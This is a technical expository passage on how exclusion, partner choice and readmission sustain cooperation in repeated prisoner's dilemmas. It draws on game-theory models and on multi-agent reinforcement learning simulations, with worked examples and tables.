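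Larger temptations require a longer or more gradual start. In one of the paper's examples, full cooperation gives each partner 8 and cheating on it yields 17. If new partners defected for one round, earning 1 each, and then cooperated fully, a serial cheater would average 9 per round, more than the 8 from full cooperation. Adding a round of limited cooperation that yields 2 lowers the cheater's average to about 6.7. Honest agents also earn less during this slow start, and they must repeat it whenever they lose a partner.

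On the internet, an exploiter can often return to the same community under a new name. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) analyses a large population in which each name carries a public record of its past moves. Players meet at random in each period, and at the end of the period newcomers replace a fraction α of them. The payoffs are T = 2, R = 1, P = 0 and S = −1. If names are permanent, players can sustain cooperation by defecting for one period against anyone that has just defected without cause. The defector gains 1 and then, if it stays, earns −1 instead of 1 in the next period, so the threat works if 2(1 − α) is at least 1, meaning at most half of the players leave per period.

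If players can change names freely, a defector can return as a newcomer and avoid the punishment. The population can respond by having established players sometimes defect against newcomers, who are expected to cooperate anyway. If a fraction α = 0.1 of the players leave each period, established players have to defect in about 58 percent of their meetings with newcomers to make changing names unprofitable. An honest newcomer can then expect a payoff of about −0.05 in its first period, compared with 1 in a population that trusts strangers. The average payoff falls from 1 to 1 − α/(2 − α), or about 0.95. The total loss is small, but newcomers bear all of it, and established players earn slightly more than they would if everyone cooperated.

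Friedman and Resnick prove that in large populations where α is below 0.3 and players occasionally make mistakes, no equilibrium (a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone) can do significantly better. If players never made mistakes, the whole population could make a new name worthless by threatening to stop cooperating after a single defection, but when mistakes happen, that threat would end cooperation for everyone at the first slip.

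The paper also describes an online support group for parents of premature babies. After one member turned out to be an impostor, the group began checking that members really were such parents, and the suspicion put off some newcomers. Some learning agents develop a similar distrust of strangers without being programmed to.

Charging an entry fee for each new name would let the population trust newcomers again. But a fee high enough to keep a rich exploiter from paying it repeatedly may also keep out honest players who are poor. Friedman and Resnick prefer a trusted intermediary that certifies one name per person in each community, using encryption so that even the intermediary doesn't learn which name belongs to whom. This restores the threat of exclusion without revealing anyone's identity, though the intermediary still has to check that an applicant hasn't already had a name.

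### Why members would expel someone useful

In the five-agent example, every cooperator gained by cutting its link to the defector. But when a group produces something together, the others may lose a member's future contributions if they expel it. *Cooperation in a Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma with Ostracism* (Hirshleifer and Rasmusen, 1989) introduces the problem with a tribe whose hunters catch more meat per head when more of them take part. One man skips the hunt, and the others expel him even though he points out that this would leave less meat for everyone.

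In their model, the group plays a fixed number of rounds that everyone knows in advance. In an ordinary prisoner's dilemma this rules out cooperation. Everyone defects in the last round because no punishment can follow, so there is nothing to lose by defecting in the round before, and the argument runs back to the start. Hirshleifer and Rasmusen add a vote before each round. A single vote removes a member from the whole group for one round, which gives each voter more power than an agent has when it can only cut its own links. The model rests on five main assumptions:

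- A defector earns more than a cooperator in the round in which it defects.
- Each additional cooperator raises the output per member.
- If everyone defects, the payoff per member doesn't depend on the size of the group.
- Belonging to a group of defectors is better than being outside the group.
- Voting to expel someone has no direct cost or benefit.

The loss from a round outside the group must also exceed the cost of cooperating.

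In the equilibrium, members cooperate until the last round. They vote to expel any member that defected, voted against another member without cause, or failed to vote against an offender. A known last round usually destroys cooperation, but here it makes the threat of expulsion credible in the round before. Everyone defects in the last round, so an expelled member would have contributed nothing and the others lose nothing by expelling it. If cooperating lowers a member's payoff by 2 and a round outside the group lowers it by 3, a member that defects in the second-to-last round gains at most 2 and then loses 3. Expelling an offender in earlier rounds reduces the group's output, but members still vote for it because any member that refuses is expelled next.

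This equilibrium is fragile because members are indifferent about expelling an offender before the last round. If expelling someone lowered their own payoff even slightly, they wouldn't do it, and cooperation would unravel. Always defecting and never expelling anyone is also an equilibrium. Hirshleifer and Rasmusen show that if members get a small satisfaction from expelling offenders, they are no longer indifferent, and cooperation until the last round becomes the only equilibrium outcome. Members will still vote to expel offenders if voting carries a small loss, as long as the satisfaction outweighs it.

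By the same argument, the threat of exclusion can deter behaviour that benefits everyone as effectively as it deters exploitation. In another of the paper's examples, six players choose in each of two rounds whether to follow a custom or abandon it. In each round, they earn 25 each if all follow it and 100 each if all abandon it. In one equilibrium, they all follow it in the first round because a player that didn't would earn 40 and then lose 150 through expulsion. They finish with 125 each instead of 200. Hirshleifer and Rasmusen mention refusing to hire Black workers as one such custom.

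### Why a victim may keep quiet

Hirshleifer and Rasmusen assume that all members see every move. On a network, often only the victim sees a defection, so other agents can join in excluding the defector only if the victim tells them. Ali and Miller (2016), in *Ostracism and Forgiveness*, ask whether the victim would want to tell them.

The simplest case has three players, Ann, Bob and Carol. Each pair meets at random times, at an average rate λ, and the players discount future payoffs at rate r. At each meeting, each partner chooses an effort a, which costs them a² and gives the other a + a². If both make the same effort, each nets a. A player who shirks while the partner works gets a + a², so shirking gains them a². The future value of an honest relationship with one partner is λa/r.

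Suppose λ = r and Ann shirks on Bob. If only Bob punishes her, a pair can sustain effort a as long as a² ≤ a, so the limit is 1. If Carol, the third player, always learned the truth and left Ann too, Ann would lose two relationships, and the limit would rise to 2. But Bob needs time to reach Carol, and Ann can cheat Carol too if she reaches her first. This makes Ann harder to deter and lowers the limit to 1.25.

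Now suppose that Ann has cheated Bob and that Bob meets Carol, who knows nothing about it. He can conceal what happened but cannot invent anything. If he tells Carol, they both exclude Ann permanently, which leaves only their own pair, and it can sustain an effort of 1. Bob gets 1 now and future meetings worth another 1, for a total of 2. If he says nothing, Carol works at 1.25, and Bob can shirk and collect 1.25 + 1.25², or about 2.8. He therefore keeps quiet and cheats Carol. If Carol's effort is a, he would tell the truth only if a + a² were no more than 2, which means an effort no higher than the pair could have sustained without any reports.

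Once Ann is gone for good, Bob can no longer lose her as a partner by misbehaving, so he has less reason to be honest with Carol, and Carol doesn't know it. Ali and Miller prove that the problem is general. When victims choose what to reveal, permanent exclusion never gives players more than they would get if each pair relied only on its own threats.

Readmission gives Bob a reason to talk. If Ann will eventually return, Bob can expect to work with her again, and he would risk losing that if he cheated Carol and was excluded himself. In the model, each offender returns at a random time, independently of the others. If all offenders returned together, the scheme would bring no improvement, because Bob would be back as soon as Ann was. With n players, temporary exclusion can do strictly better than permanent exclusion if r < 2λ(n − 3). When λ equals r, four players are enough.

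The result depends on meetings being private. If everyone knew who had met and when, Bob's silence about a meeting would show that he was hiding something, and permanent exclusion would work. Some people also report defectors even when they gain nothing material by it. In an experiment by Kamei and Putterman (2015), most cooperators paid to report a defecting partner when the report could reduce the defector's future gains and help the defector's next partner. But these participants gave up only the cost of the report, while Bob would also give up the profit from cheating Carol.

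### False accusations

An agent that can trigger exclusion with a report can also threaten to lie. Barron and Guo (2020), in *The Use and Misuse of Coordinated Punishments*, model a long-lived party, such as a firm, that deals with one worker after another. Each worker chooses how hard to work, the firm decides what to pay, and the worker then sends a message that later workers can see. Suppose a bad report would cost the firm 10 in future business. A worker can then demand up to 10 for not sending one, whether or not they did the job. Since effort doesn't affect what workers can demand, they make no effort, and cooperation collapses entirely.

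Barron and Guo assume in their model that workers carry out their threats, though they don't expect everyone to do so in practice. But they describe Airbnb hosts who changed guests' accommodation at the last minute and deterred refund requests by writing scathing reviews of guests who complained. They also describe sellers in the early days of eBay who extorted good reviews by threatening buyers with bad ones.

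Investigations can restore some cooperation when they produce evidence about the workers' effort, because honest workers can then trigger harsher punishment than shirkers can. Evidence about whether the firm paid typically doesn't help, because it cannot show whether the worker deserved the money. An agent deciding whether to drop a partner on someone else's word would therefore want to know how the accuser behaved.

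### Misread moves and frozen trust

Agents can also exclude faithful partners when nobody lies. Suppose an agent misreads 5 percent of cooperative moves as defections, perhaps because messages get lost. If it cuts a link at the first apparent defection, the probability that it drops an always-cooperating partner within 20 rounds is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64 percent. If it waits for two apparent defections in a row, the probability is about 4.4 percent. On average, a faithful partner lasts 20 rounds under the first rule and 420 under the second.

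Either of two linked agents can make this mistake. Suppose five agents always cooperate, are all linked to one another, and all follow the stricter rule. Each link has about a 13 percent chance of surviving 20 rounds, because it ends if either agent misreads a single move. If the agents form no new links, only one or two of the original ten are likely to remain, and each agent has a 58 percent chance of having none.

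Even when some agents are defectors, most of those excluded may be cooperators. Suppose that 90 percent of an agent's partners always cooperate and 10 percent always defect, and that the agent always recognizes a defection. It drops all the defectors after the first round, so every later cut removes a cooperator. About 85 percent of the partners it drops within 20 rounds are cooperators.

The patient rule prevents most of these mistakes but makes exploitation easier. A partner that always defects can exploit an agent twice, instead of once, before the agent cuts the link. A partner that alternates between defection and cooperation earns 5 and 3, an average of 4 per round, and keeps the link until one of its cooperative moves is misread. The trust estimate from the five-agent example also limits mistaken cuts. With a threshold of 0.5, an agent has only about a 5.3 percent chance of dropping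 a faithful partner, however long the link lasts, and nearly all of that risk falls in the first round. However, the agent responds slowly to a partner that starts defecting after a long record of cooperation.

A mistaken cut is hard to correct because it also stops the evidence that would reveal the mistake. After one misread move, the trust estimate for a stranger is 1/3. If the link stayed in place, one correctly read move would bring the estimate back to 0.5 and a second would raise it to 0.6, but once the link is cut, the estimate stays at 1/3. Mistakenly keeping a link to a defector tends to correct itself because the defector's further defections are visible. Reports from other neighbours could restore trust in an excluded agent, but an agent that has lost all its links cannot produce new evidence for anyone.

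The forgetting factor described earlier doesn't solve this, because it discounts old evidence only when new evidence arrives. An agent could instead discount old evidence as time passes. If each observation lost a fifth of its weight per round, the estimate would recover from 0.33 to 0.47 within ten rounds, but it would recover just as fast for a real defector.

### Letting excluded agents back in

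An agent can get new evidence by offering a former partner a trial round. With the payoffs used here, the trial costs it 1 if the partner defects and brings in 3 if the partner cooperates. If 85 percent of former partners are faithful, a trial is worth about 2.4 on average, compared with nothing if the link stays cut. The calculation changes if exploiters know that a trial will follow, because exclusion then costs them less. If it lasts k rounds, the deterrence condition becomes

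T − R ≤ (d + d² + … + d^k) × (R − V).

The table shows the lowest d at which the threat still works, with T = 5 and R = 3.

| Length of exclusion | Excluded agent earns nothing | Excluded agent earns 2.5 per round |
|---|---|---|
| 1 round | 0.67 | Never works |
| 2 rounds | 0.46 | Never works |
| 5 rounds | 0.40 | 0.93 |
| 10 rounds | 0.40 | 0.82 |
| Permanent | 0.40 | 0.80 |

When excluded agents earn nothing, permanent exclusion deters hardly any more of them than a two-round exclusion does, so they can be readmitted early with little loss of deterrence. If an exploiter has good alternatives, exclusion for four rounds or fewer deters nobody, and a faithful agent dropped by mistake has to wait as long as a real exploiter.

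In experiments on exclusion and return, Solda (2018) found that longer exclusion disciplined people more after they returned, but only if the group's members hadn't chosen its length. Letting people return sooner also limited retaliation.

A group can shorten exclusion without making defection more attractive if it requires offenders to give something up to be readmitted. Ali and Miller construct a three-player version in which an offender is readmitted by working while its partner shirks, and loses exactly as much by doing so as it gains from being forgiven. In their model, a player can be found guilty only on true evidence. Where agents misread moves or believe false reports, agents that never defected also bear this loss.

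## Why leaving defectors changes what a learning agent is rewarded for

An agent can respond to exclusion without foreseeing it, by trying both cooperating and defecting many times and coming to favour whichever turned out better. Russell and colleagues, in their paper on partner selection, worked out mathematically what such an agent learns when its moves affect which partner it gets next. Their agents don't copy anyone, so a defector that starts to cooperate does so because of its own experience.

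Each agent has a cooperation rate x, the probability that it cooperates in a given round. It learns by policy gradient, a method that shifts probability towards moves followed by higher reward. It stores its cooperation rate as a score z, where x = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). After cooperating, it raises z by 2αG(1 − x), and after defecting, it lowers z by 2αGx, where α is the learning rate and G is everything it earns from that round to the end of the episode. With α = 0.01, an agent's cooperation rate rises from 50 percent to about 55 percent if it cooperates and G is 20, and falls to about 45 percent if it defects and G is 21. Either move can become more likely in a single episode, but over many episodes the move with the higher average reward becomes more likely.

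An episode has a fixed number of rounds. The learning agent starts with a random partner from the population, and after each round it keeps or replaces its partner according to a fixed rule. It updates its cooperation rate when the episode ends.

The payoffs depend on two numbers, b and c, with b > c > 0. An agent receives b if its partner cooperates, plus c if the agent itself defects. Each agent therefore gets b when both cooperate and c when both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets b + c and the cooperator gets 0. In any single round, an agent earns c more by defecting than by cooperating, whatever its partner does.

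Russell and colleagues compare four rules for keeping a partner:

- Out-for-Tat: stay only if both agents cooperated.
- Reverse Out-for-Tat: stay only if both agents defected.
- Always stay.
- Always switch.

### How a move affects the next partner

In an episode of two rounds, the first move can influence who the second partner is. Let Y be the first partner's cooperation rate and μ the average rate in the population. Under Out-for-Tat, a learner that cooperates keeps its partner with probability Y. Otherwise it gets a replacement, which cooperates at the average rate μ. Writing E for the average over all possible first partners, the expected cooperation rate of the second partner is

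E[Y² + (1 − Y)μ] = μ + E[Y²] − μ².

A learner that defects always gets a replacement, so its second partner cooperates at rate μ on average. The difference, E[Y²] − μ², is the variance of cooperation rates in the population, which is the average squared distance from the mean. Cooperating in the first round therefore costs c immediately and brings in b times the variance in the second. Cooperating in the second round also costs c, but the episode is over before it can bring a better partner. The net incentive to cooperate is

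b × variance − 2c.

Let b = 20 and c = 1, and suppose that half the agents cooperate 90 percent of the time and the other half 10 percent. Every agent is 0.4 away from the mean of 0.5, so the variance is 0.16. A learner that cooperates has a 45 percent chance of keeping a partner from the cooperative half, a 5 percent chance of keeping one from the other half, and a 50 percent chance of getting a new one. Its second partner cooperates 66 percent of the time on average, compared with 50 percent if the learner defects. This increase of 0.16 is worth 3.2 points, and subtracting 2 leaves an incentive of +1.2.

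Partner choice can reward cooperation only if some partners are better than others. If everyone cooperates half the time, the average cooperation rate is the same but the variance is zero. A partner that has just cooperated is then no more likely to cooperate than a stranger, so keeping it gains nothing, and the incentive is −2.

This requirement doesn't apply to every model with changing links. In Russell and colleagues' imitation model, even a nearly uniform population can drift towards cooperation, because cooperating more strengthens an agent's existing links. In the policy-gradient model, an agent can only exchange one partner for another.

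The incentive also depends on how the agent assigns credit. The agent attributes the second-round reward partly to its first move, although it has no information about why its partner stayed. If it credited each move only with the payoff from the same round, the incentive would be −2c under every rule.

### How large the benefit has to be

The variance of numbers between 0 and 1 can't exceed 1/4, and it reaches 1/4 only when half the agents always cooperate and half always defect. The incentive in a two-round episode can therefore be positive only if b > 8c. Russell and colleagues give b > 4c as a necessary condition for two rounds, which is correct but too weak. With b = 6 and c = 1, the incentive is at most 1.5 − 2 = −0.5. Their proofs use the full −2c term, so the weaker condition doesn't affect their theorems.

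Longer episodes help because only the last round's cooperation can never bring a better partner. For an episode of H rounds, the paper's appendix shows that the incentive is at least

(H − 1)(b × variance − c) − c.

At the maximum variance, this bound is positive when b exceeds 8c for two rounds, 6c for three and 4.4c for eleven. The requirement approaches 4c as episodes get longer. The bound leaves out some of the benefit of keeping a good partner for several rounds, so the true requirement can be lower. Russell and colleagues also prove that under Out-for-Tat, cooperating never makes a later partner less cooperative on average, so if the incentive is positive for two rounds, it is positive for any longer episode.

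### Why the reverse rule works as well

In a two-round episode, Reverse Out-for-Tat gives a learner exactly the same incentive as Out-for-Tat, even though it splits up cooperators and keeps defectors together. A learner that cooperates always gets a new partner, while one that defects risks keeping a partner that also defects. The table shows the expected cooperation rate of the second partner in the worked example.

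| Rule | After cooperating | After defecting | Net incentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out-for-Tat | 0.66 | 0.50 | +1.2 |
| Reverse Out-for-Tat | 0.50 | 0.34 | +1.2 |
| Always stay | 0.50 | 0.50 | −2 |
| Always switch | 0.50 | 0.50 | −2 |

Under the first two rules, cooperating raises the expected rate of an agent's next partner by 0.16. Out-for-Tat lets cooperators keep good partners, while the reverse rule keeps defectors with bad ones. The incentive therefore comes from sorting, which ties an agent's move to the quality of its next partner, and doesn't require anyone to punish defectors by leaving them.

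The reverse rule is worse for the agents, however. It rewards cooperation but does not protect cooperators, because the second partner is less cooperative than under the other rule whatever the learner does. This lowers the learner's score by 3.2 points on average.

In longer episodes, the rules also differ in which agents they influence most. Over three rounds, the incentive is 3.4 + 3.2x under Out-for-Tat and 3.4 + 3.2(1 − x) under the reverse rule. For an agent that cooperates 90 percent of the time, that is about 6.3 under Out-for-Tat and 3.7 under the reverse rule. For an agent that cooperates 10 percent of the time, the two figures are swapped. Out-for-Tat has more influence on frequent cooperators because they are likely to keep a good partner by cooperating again, while the reverse rule has more influence on frequent defectors because they are likely to remain stuck with a bad partner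 by defecting again.

If agents always stay or always switch, a learner's move has no effect on its next partner's cooperation rate. The incentive to cooperate is therefore −c per round, and Russell and colleagues prove that the population converges on complete defection. Always staying fails to sustain cooperation because these agents have no memory, so a partner that stays can't retaliate. In the Beijing experiment, by contrast, students who had to stay with the same partner cooperated most.

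Random switching can also lead to cooperation when agents have memory. *Selfish optimization and collective learning in populations* (McAvoy, Mori and Plotkin, 2021) simulated 1,000 learners whose next move could depend on what both players had just done. Each pair played about 10,000 rounds on average before its members updated their strategies. When the pairs were permanent, most ended in defection. When learners got a random new partner after each of these long games, average payoffs fell at first and then rose until everyone cooperated. Learners did not choose whom to leave, but a defector could face retaliation for thousands of rounds before it changed partners. The policy-gradient model's finding that always switch fails is therefore limited to agents that change partners every round and remember nothing.

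### Why cooperation stops short of 100 percent

Averaged over many episodes, an agent's cooperation rate changes at the speed

dx/dt = 2αx²(1 − x)² × incentive.

In two-round episodes the incentive is the same for everyone, so if it is positive, all agents become more cooperative, including those that mostly defected. As their cooperation rates approach 1, however, the variance in those rates falls, which weakens the incentive because partner choice sorts agents by their differences. Cooperation stops rising when b times the variance equals 2c, and Russell and colleagues prove that this happens before the population reaches full cooperation.

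With b = 20 and c = 1, the process stops when the variance falls from 0.16 to 0.1. By then, one half of the population cooperates about 95 percent of the time, up from 90, and the other half about 31 percent, up from 10. Average cooperation has risen from 50 to 63 percent. The less cooperative half has reformed only partly, since it still defects more often than not.

A variance below the threshold doesn't always lead to complete defection either. Suppose the two halves start at 95 and 50 percent. The variance is about 0.05, so the incentive is negative and everyone becomes less cooperative. But the less cooperative half changes much faster, which widens the gap until the incentive returns to zero and the decline stops. The halves are then at about 94 and 31 percent, almost where the other population ended up. The initial variance determines whether cooperation first rises or falls, but the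 final level depends on how the differences change along the way.

The speed formula also implies that committed defectors are the slowest to learn to cooperate. An agent that cooperates 1 percent of the time rarely finds out what reward cooperation brings. An agent that cooperates 50 percent of the time, with the same incentive, changes more than 600 times as fast.

### What chance adds

The formula describes average learning, but individual agents' luck varies. In the worked example, one round can bring from 0 to 21 points, while the incentive to cooperate over the whole episode is only 1.2. An agent that happens to meet cooperators whenever it defects may learn to defect, even though cooperating is better on average.

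Russell and colleagues therefore add random movement to the average change in each agent's cooperation rate, matching its size to the variance of the learning algorithm's updates. They then track the cooperation rates in the population with a Fokker-Planck equation, which describes how a distribution changes under steady and random movement.

A smaller learning rate α reduces the effect of chance. If α is ten times smaller, an agent needs ten times as many episodes to make the same average progress. Each random step is also ten times smaller and adds a hundredth as much variance, so chance adds only a tenth as much variance in total over those episodes.

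The learning rate can decide whether cooperation gets started. If everyone begins at 50 percent, the incentive is −2c, and average learning alone leads to defection. With a low learning rate, the population stays close to that path. With a higher one, random updates push some agents up and others down, creating the differences that Out-for-Tat depends on. In the paper's simulations from this starting point, raising the learning rate was enough to produce a cluster of cooperators. It also made the equation less accurate, because the equation treats learning as continuous rather than as a series of large jumps.

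The mathematical guarantees are weaker when the model includes chance. If the incentive is positive and the learning rate is low enough, average cooperation rises at first, but it may not keep rising. Russell and colleagues prove that at least one stable distribution exists. There can be several, so where the population ends up depends on where it starts. They expect agents to gather near complete cooperation and complete defection, because random movement fades at both extremes.

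To test the equation, they ran 30 simulations for each rule, each with 1,000 agents and 5 million episodes (about 5,000 per agent). They used b = 3, c = 0.1, α = 0.01 and two-round episodes. Under Out-for-Tat and its reverse, the population split into a cluster of cooperators and a cluster of defectors. Defection took over under the other two rules. The equation closely matched the distribution of cooperation rates for all four rules.

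These simulations also suggest that cooperation can develop from a variance below the threshold when chance plays a part. With b = 3 and c = 0.1, the incentive is positive only if the variance exceeds about 0.067. The main simulations started with most agents near 50 percent and a variance of 0.05, which gives an incentive of −0.05. On average, learning would have lowered cooperation at first, so the cooperative cluster probably formed largely through random variation. Cooperators also gave up little compared with the benefit, since b was 30 times as large as c. The close match shows that the equation describes this model well, but it doesn't test whether the assumptions hold for other learning agents.

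### Where replacements come from

In this model, a defector that loses its partner immediately gets another, drawn at random from the whole population. It never becomes isolated, and the worst that can happen when an Out-for-Tat agent leaves it is that it gets an average partner. In a real population, the agents looking for partners after a round of Out-for-Tat would be less cooperative than average, as they are in the model by Zhang and colleagues.

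This makes the incentive in the worked example too small. Suppose everyone starts in a pair and agents without a partner can only meet one another. After one round of Out-for-Tat, the agents looking for partners cooperate only 39 percent of the time on average. A learner that defected has to take one of them, while a learner that cooperated can expect a partner in the second round that cooperates 61 percent of the time, because it may have kept its first one. The difference grows from 0.16 to 0.21, and the net incentive grows from 1.2 to about 2.3.

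The reverse rule gives the same 61 and 39 percent in this example. It keeps defectors together, so the agents looking for new partners are more cooperative than average. It therefore fails to protect cooperators because of the assumption about replacements, at least when the population is evenly split.

The model also covers only pairs. An agent with several partners could lose one and keep exploiting the rest, so a single defection might affect its future rewards less. The model assumes that every agent, including defectors, follows the same leaving rule. The analysis shows how that rule would affect whether agents learn to cooperate, but not whether they would choose the rule. However, *To Promote Full Cooperation in Social Dilemmas, Agents Need to Unlearn Loyalty*, by Leung, Lenaerts and Turrini, found that agents can learn Out-for-Tat for themselves.

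## Simulations of agents that learn whom to keep as partners

In the policy-gradient model, the modeller set the rule for leaving, and the agents learned only how often to cooperate. In other simulations, agents also learn which partners to choose or keep. *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems* (Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi, 2019) gave each agent one neural network for choosing a partner and another for playing the prisoner's dilemma. The agents' only reward was their payoff from the game, with T = 4, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0.

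In each round, every agent saw every other agent's last move and picked one agent to play with. The chosen agent could not refuse, and several agents could pick the same one. When two agents played, each based its move only on the other's last move, which might have been against a different agent. An agent could therefore learn only four strategies: always cooperate, always defect, Tit-for-Tat, or the reverse of Tit-for-Tat.

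The agents used Q-learning. A Q-learner keeps an estimate, called Q, of the total reward that will follow from each action in each situation. After acting, it moves the estimate part of the way towards

r + γ × (best estimate in the next situation),

where r is the reward it has just received and γ is the weight it gives to the future. A learning rate α sets how far the estimate moves. Suppose an agent's estimate for defecting is 10. It defects and earns 4, but finds itself in a situation where its best estimate is 5. With γ = 0.99 and α = 0.05, the target is 8.95, so the estimate falls from 10 to about 9.95. Many small corrections like this can teach an agent that a move spoils its later rounds. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate but sometimes acts at random, which lets it keep testing the alternatives.

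Across 14 runs by Anastassacos and colleagues, agents first learned to defect, because they picked partners almost blindly and cooperating brought them nothing in return. After about 2,500 episodes, they had become good at finding and exploiting agents that had just cooperated. Exploitation began to fall at about 5,000 episodes, as agents learned to defect against known defectors. After about 15,000 episodes, most encounters ended in mutual cooperation and most agents played something close to Tit-for-Tat. When agents were paired at random, they learned to defect and kept defecting.

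Agents benefited from cooperating because it attracted partners. An agent that cooperates scores 1 point less in the current game than if it had defected, whatever its opponent does. But other agents pick a recent cooperator more often, and extra games can't lower its total because no payoff is below 0. A single extra game of mutual defection adds 1 point, which makes up for the loss. Attracting partners would be riskier with the payoffs from the five-agent example, where an exploited agent loses a point.

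Agents in this simulation could not refuse to play with an agent that picked them, so even a known defector had a partner in every round. Its victims could defend themselves only by retaliating, which may be why the agents learned Tit-for-Tat. *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation* (2023) keeps this rule in a later design, in which agents choose partners by reputation and play ten rounds with them.

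### A two-agent test of cause and effect

When a whole population learns everything at once, it is hard to tell whether partner choice leads to cooperation or the reverse. In *Deconstructing Cooperation and Ostracism via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Ueshima, Omidshafiei and Shirado (2023) tried to separate these two effects by simulating only two agents and sometimes fixing part of one agent's behaviour.

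Each agent had separate networks for playing and for linking. An episode had 10 steps and began with the agents linked. Ueshima and colleagues let the agents rewire at every step, every second step or never. Whenever they could rewire, each agent chose whether to connect, and they were linked only if both chose to be. Linked agents then played with payoffs T = 2, R = 1, P = 0 and S = −1, while unlinked agents earned 0. Ueshima and colleagues trained each pair for 200,000 episodes and repeated each condition 15 times with different random numbers.

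| Fixed behaviour of one agent | No rewiring | Every second step | Every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No cooperation | No cooperation | No cooperation |
| Always cooperates | Cooperation collapses | Cooperation collapses | Cooperation dips, then recovers |
| Plays Tit-for-Tat | Cooperation in most runs | Cooperation in most runs, but slower | Fast and lasting cooperation |
| Links only to a partner that just cooperated | No cooperation | No cooperation | No cooperation |

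Two agents that learned everything from scratch ended up defecting, no matter how often they could rewire their links. An agent that always cooperated fared better, but only if it could reconsider the link at every step, because otherwise its partner learned to exploit it.

By the end of training, the unconditional cooperator with full rewiring tried to connect 63.4 percent of the time after its partner had cooperated and 39.9 percent after its partner had defected, so it had learned to ostracise without being programmed to. With rewiring at every second step, the figures were 32.7 and 28.5 percent, so it mostly withdrew, whatever its partner had done. In the pairs without a fixed policy and the pairs with a Tit-for-Tat player, agents chose to connect more than 80 percent of the time even after a defection. A defector can't lose anything by linking to another defector, and a Tit-for-Tat player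 can protect itself by defecting.

On average, the cooperator accepts a cooperating partner 63.4 percent of the time and a defecting one 39.9 percent of the time, so a partner that always wants the link earns more by defecting. If it always cooperates, it earns 1 per linked step, or about 0.63 per step overall. If it always defects, it earns 2 per linked step, or about 0.80 overall. Cooperation earns more only if the cooperator accepts a defecting partner less than half as often as a cooperating one. The averages may combine runs in which the cooperator became strict and its partner learned to cooperate with runs in which neither happened.

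Ueshima and colleagues also tested whether the opportunity to rewire is enough by itself to produce cooperation. They switched off learning in the linking networks, so each of the two agents chose at random to link half the time. The agents were therefore linked in only a quarter of the steps, and they developed almost no mutual cooperation. The researchers conclude that learning to ostracise matters, rather than having the opportunity to rewire.

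The experiment supports this conclusion better for the unconditional cooperator than for Tit-for-Tat. Agents in the Tit-for-Tat pairs learned to connect most of the time regardless of what the other had done, so learning increased their contact without making them more selective. Contact can't explain the result for the unconditional cooperator, because cooperation also collapsed when the two agents were permanently linked. The cooperator's learned preference for a cooperating partner is probably the explanation.

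The last row of the table shows the reverse test. One agent always ostracised a defecting partner but could still learn to defect. Both agents soon defected, and cooperation never developed. Ueshima and colleagues conclude that ostracism develops from cooperation and then reinforces it, but can't create it on its own.

The design makes this result hard to avoid. Isolation and mutual defection both yield 0, so an agent loses nothing when a defector disconnects from it, and no third agent was present that might have offered either of them something better. If the ostracising agent had always cooperated, its partner could have received 10 per episode by cooperating throughout, compared with 2 for defecting once and then staying cut off, but no condition combined the two fixed rules in one agent.

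### Learning to leave before learning to cooperate

In larger populations, agents have learned the two skills in the opposite order. *Learning Partner Selection Rules that Sustain Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (Leung and Turrini, 2024) simulated 20 agents that each had one partner at a time. Before each round, either partner could end the match, and the model then paired available agents at random. Everyone played in every round, with payoffs T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. Agents decided whether to leave and whether to cooperate based on their partner's last move, which they could see even if the partner was new.

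The agents learned to defect within 500 episodes of 20 rounds each. Over the next 2,500 episodes, more and more of them learned either to follow Out-for-Tat or to stay with any partner. These two rules then dominated, but mutual cooperation overtook mutual defection only after about 20,000 episodes. Nearly 80 percent of agents cooperated after 100,000 episodes, and in longer runs cooperation levelled off at around 85 percent.

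Leung and Turrini explain that Out-for-Tat is much easier to learn than Tit-for-Tat. This is because leaving a defector raises an agent's expected payoff in the next round, as long as some available agents cooperate. Suppose that the current partner will defect again and that a new partner would cooperate with probability q. A cooperator earns 0 in the next round if it stays and 3q on average if it leaves. A defector earns 1 if it stays and 1 + 4q on average if it leaves. Cooperating, in contrast, lowers an agent's immediate payoff by 1 or 2 points and can benefit it only in later rounds.

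Defectors therefore have a selfish reason to learn Out-for-Tat, and they do learn it. Once many agents follow the rule, it separates cooperators from defectors, as in the model of Zhang and colleagues, and leaves the defectors searching for partners. Late in training, defectors made most of the decisions to leave. In the run that Leung and Turrini examined agent by agent, only two of the 20 agents were still defecting at the end. If the other 18 stay in cooperative pairs, these two can meet only each other. They earn 20 points each per episode, while each cooperator earns 60.

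Exclusion may also make it harder for the last two agents to start cooperating. If one cooperates while the other defects, it earns 0 instead of 1. It learns that cooperating earns more only if the other agent also cooperates or one of the cooperative pairs breaks up.

When Leung and Turrini imposed Out-for-Tat on every agent, more than 80 percent again learned to cooperate, and mutual defection declined sooner. So imposing this leaving rule was enough for cooperation to develop in this population, although it had failed in the two-agent test.

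Leung and colleagues found that agents on a network also adopt Out-for-Tat early. Their 1,000 agents had an average of 30 links each in the main simulations. The agents learned when to cut links but still copied each other's moves in the game, as in the model of Santos and colleagues. After a cut, one of the two agents, chosen at random, received a link to a random member of the population, and the other earned 0 for that step. In the hardest game, with T = 2, R = 1, P = 0 and S = −1, the average rewards depend on the fraction of cooperators x.

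| Agent | Partner | Reward for staying | Average reward for leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperator | Cooperator | 1 | x − 0.5 |
| Cooperator | Defector | −1 | x − 0.5 |
| Defector | Cooperator | 2 | x |
| Defector | Defector | 0 | x |

If half the population cooperates, a cooperator expects 0 from leaving and a defector expects 0.5. At any value of x, both do better by staying with a cooperator, and neither does worse by leaving a defector. Early in the simulations, more than 90 percent of agents adopted Out-for-Tat at every updating rate for which the paper traces its spread. Cooperation still declined at low updating rates. It won only if links changed fast enough relative to the rate of copying, and they had to change faster when agents learned the leaving rule than when the modeller imposed it.

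Where defection won, some agents gave up Out-for-Tat and stayed with any partner. Leung and colleagues call this loyalty, reasoning that a replacement would probably be another defector. With these payoffs it looks more like indifference, because as x approaches 0, a defector earns almost the same by staying with another defector as by leaving, so it has little evidence that either choice is better.

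The leaving rule worked less well at very high updating rates when the modeller imposed it from the start. Agents cut their links to defectors so quickly that some defectors ended up in pairs, linked only to each other. The model didn't let them drop their last link, which left them no cooperator to copy. This lowered overall cooperation.

### Why two agents learn differently from twenty

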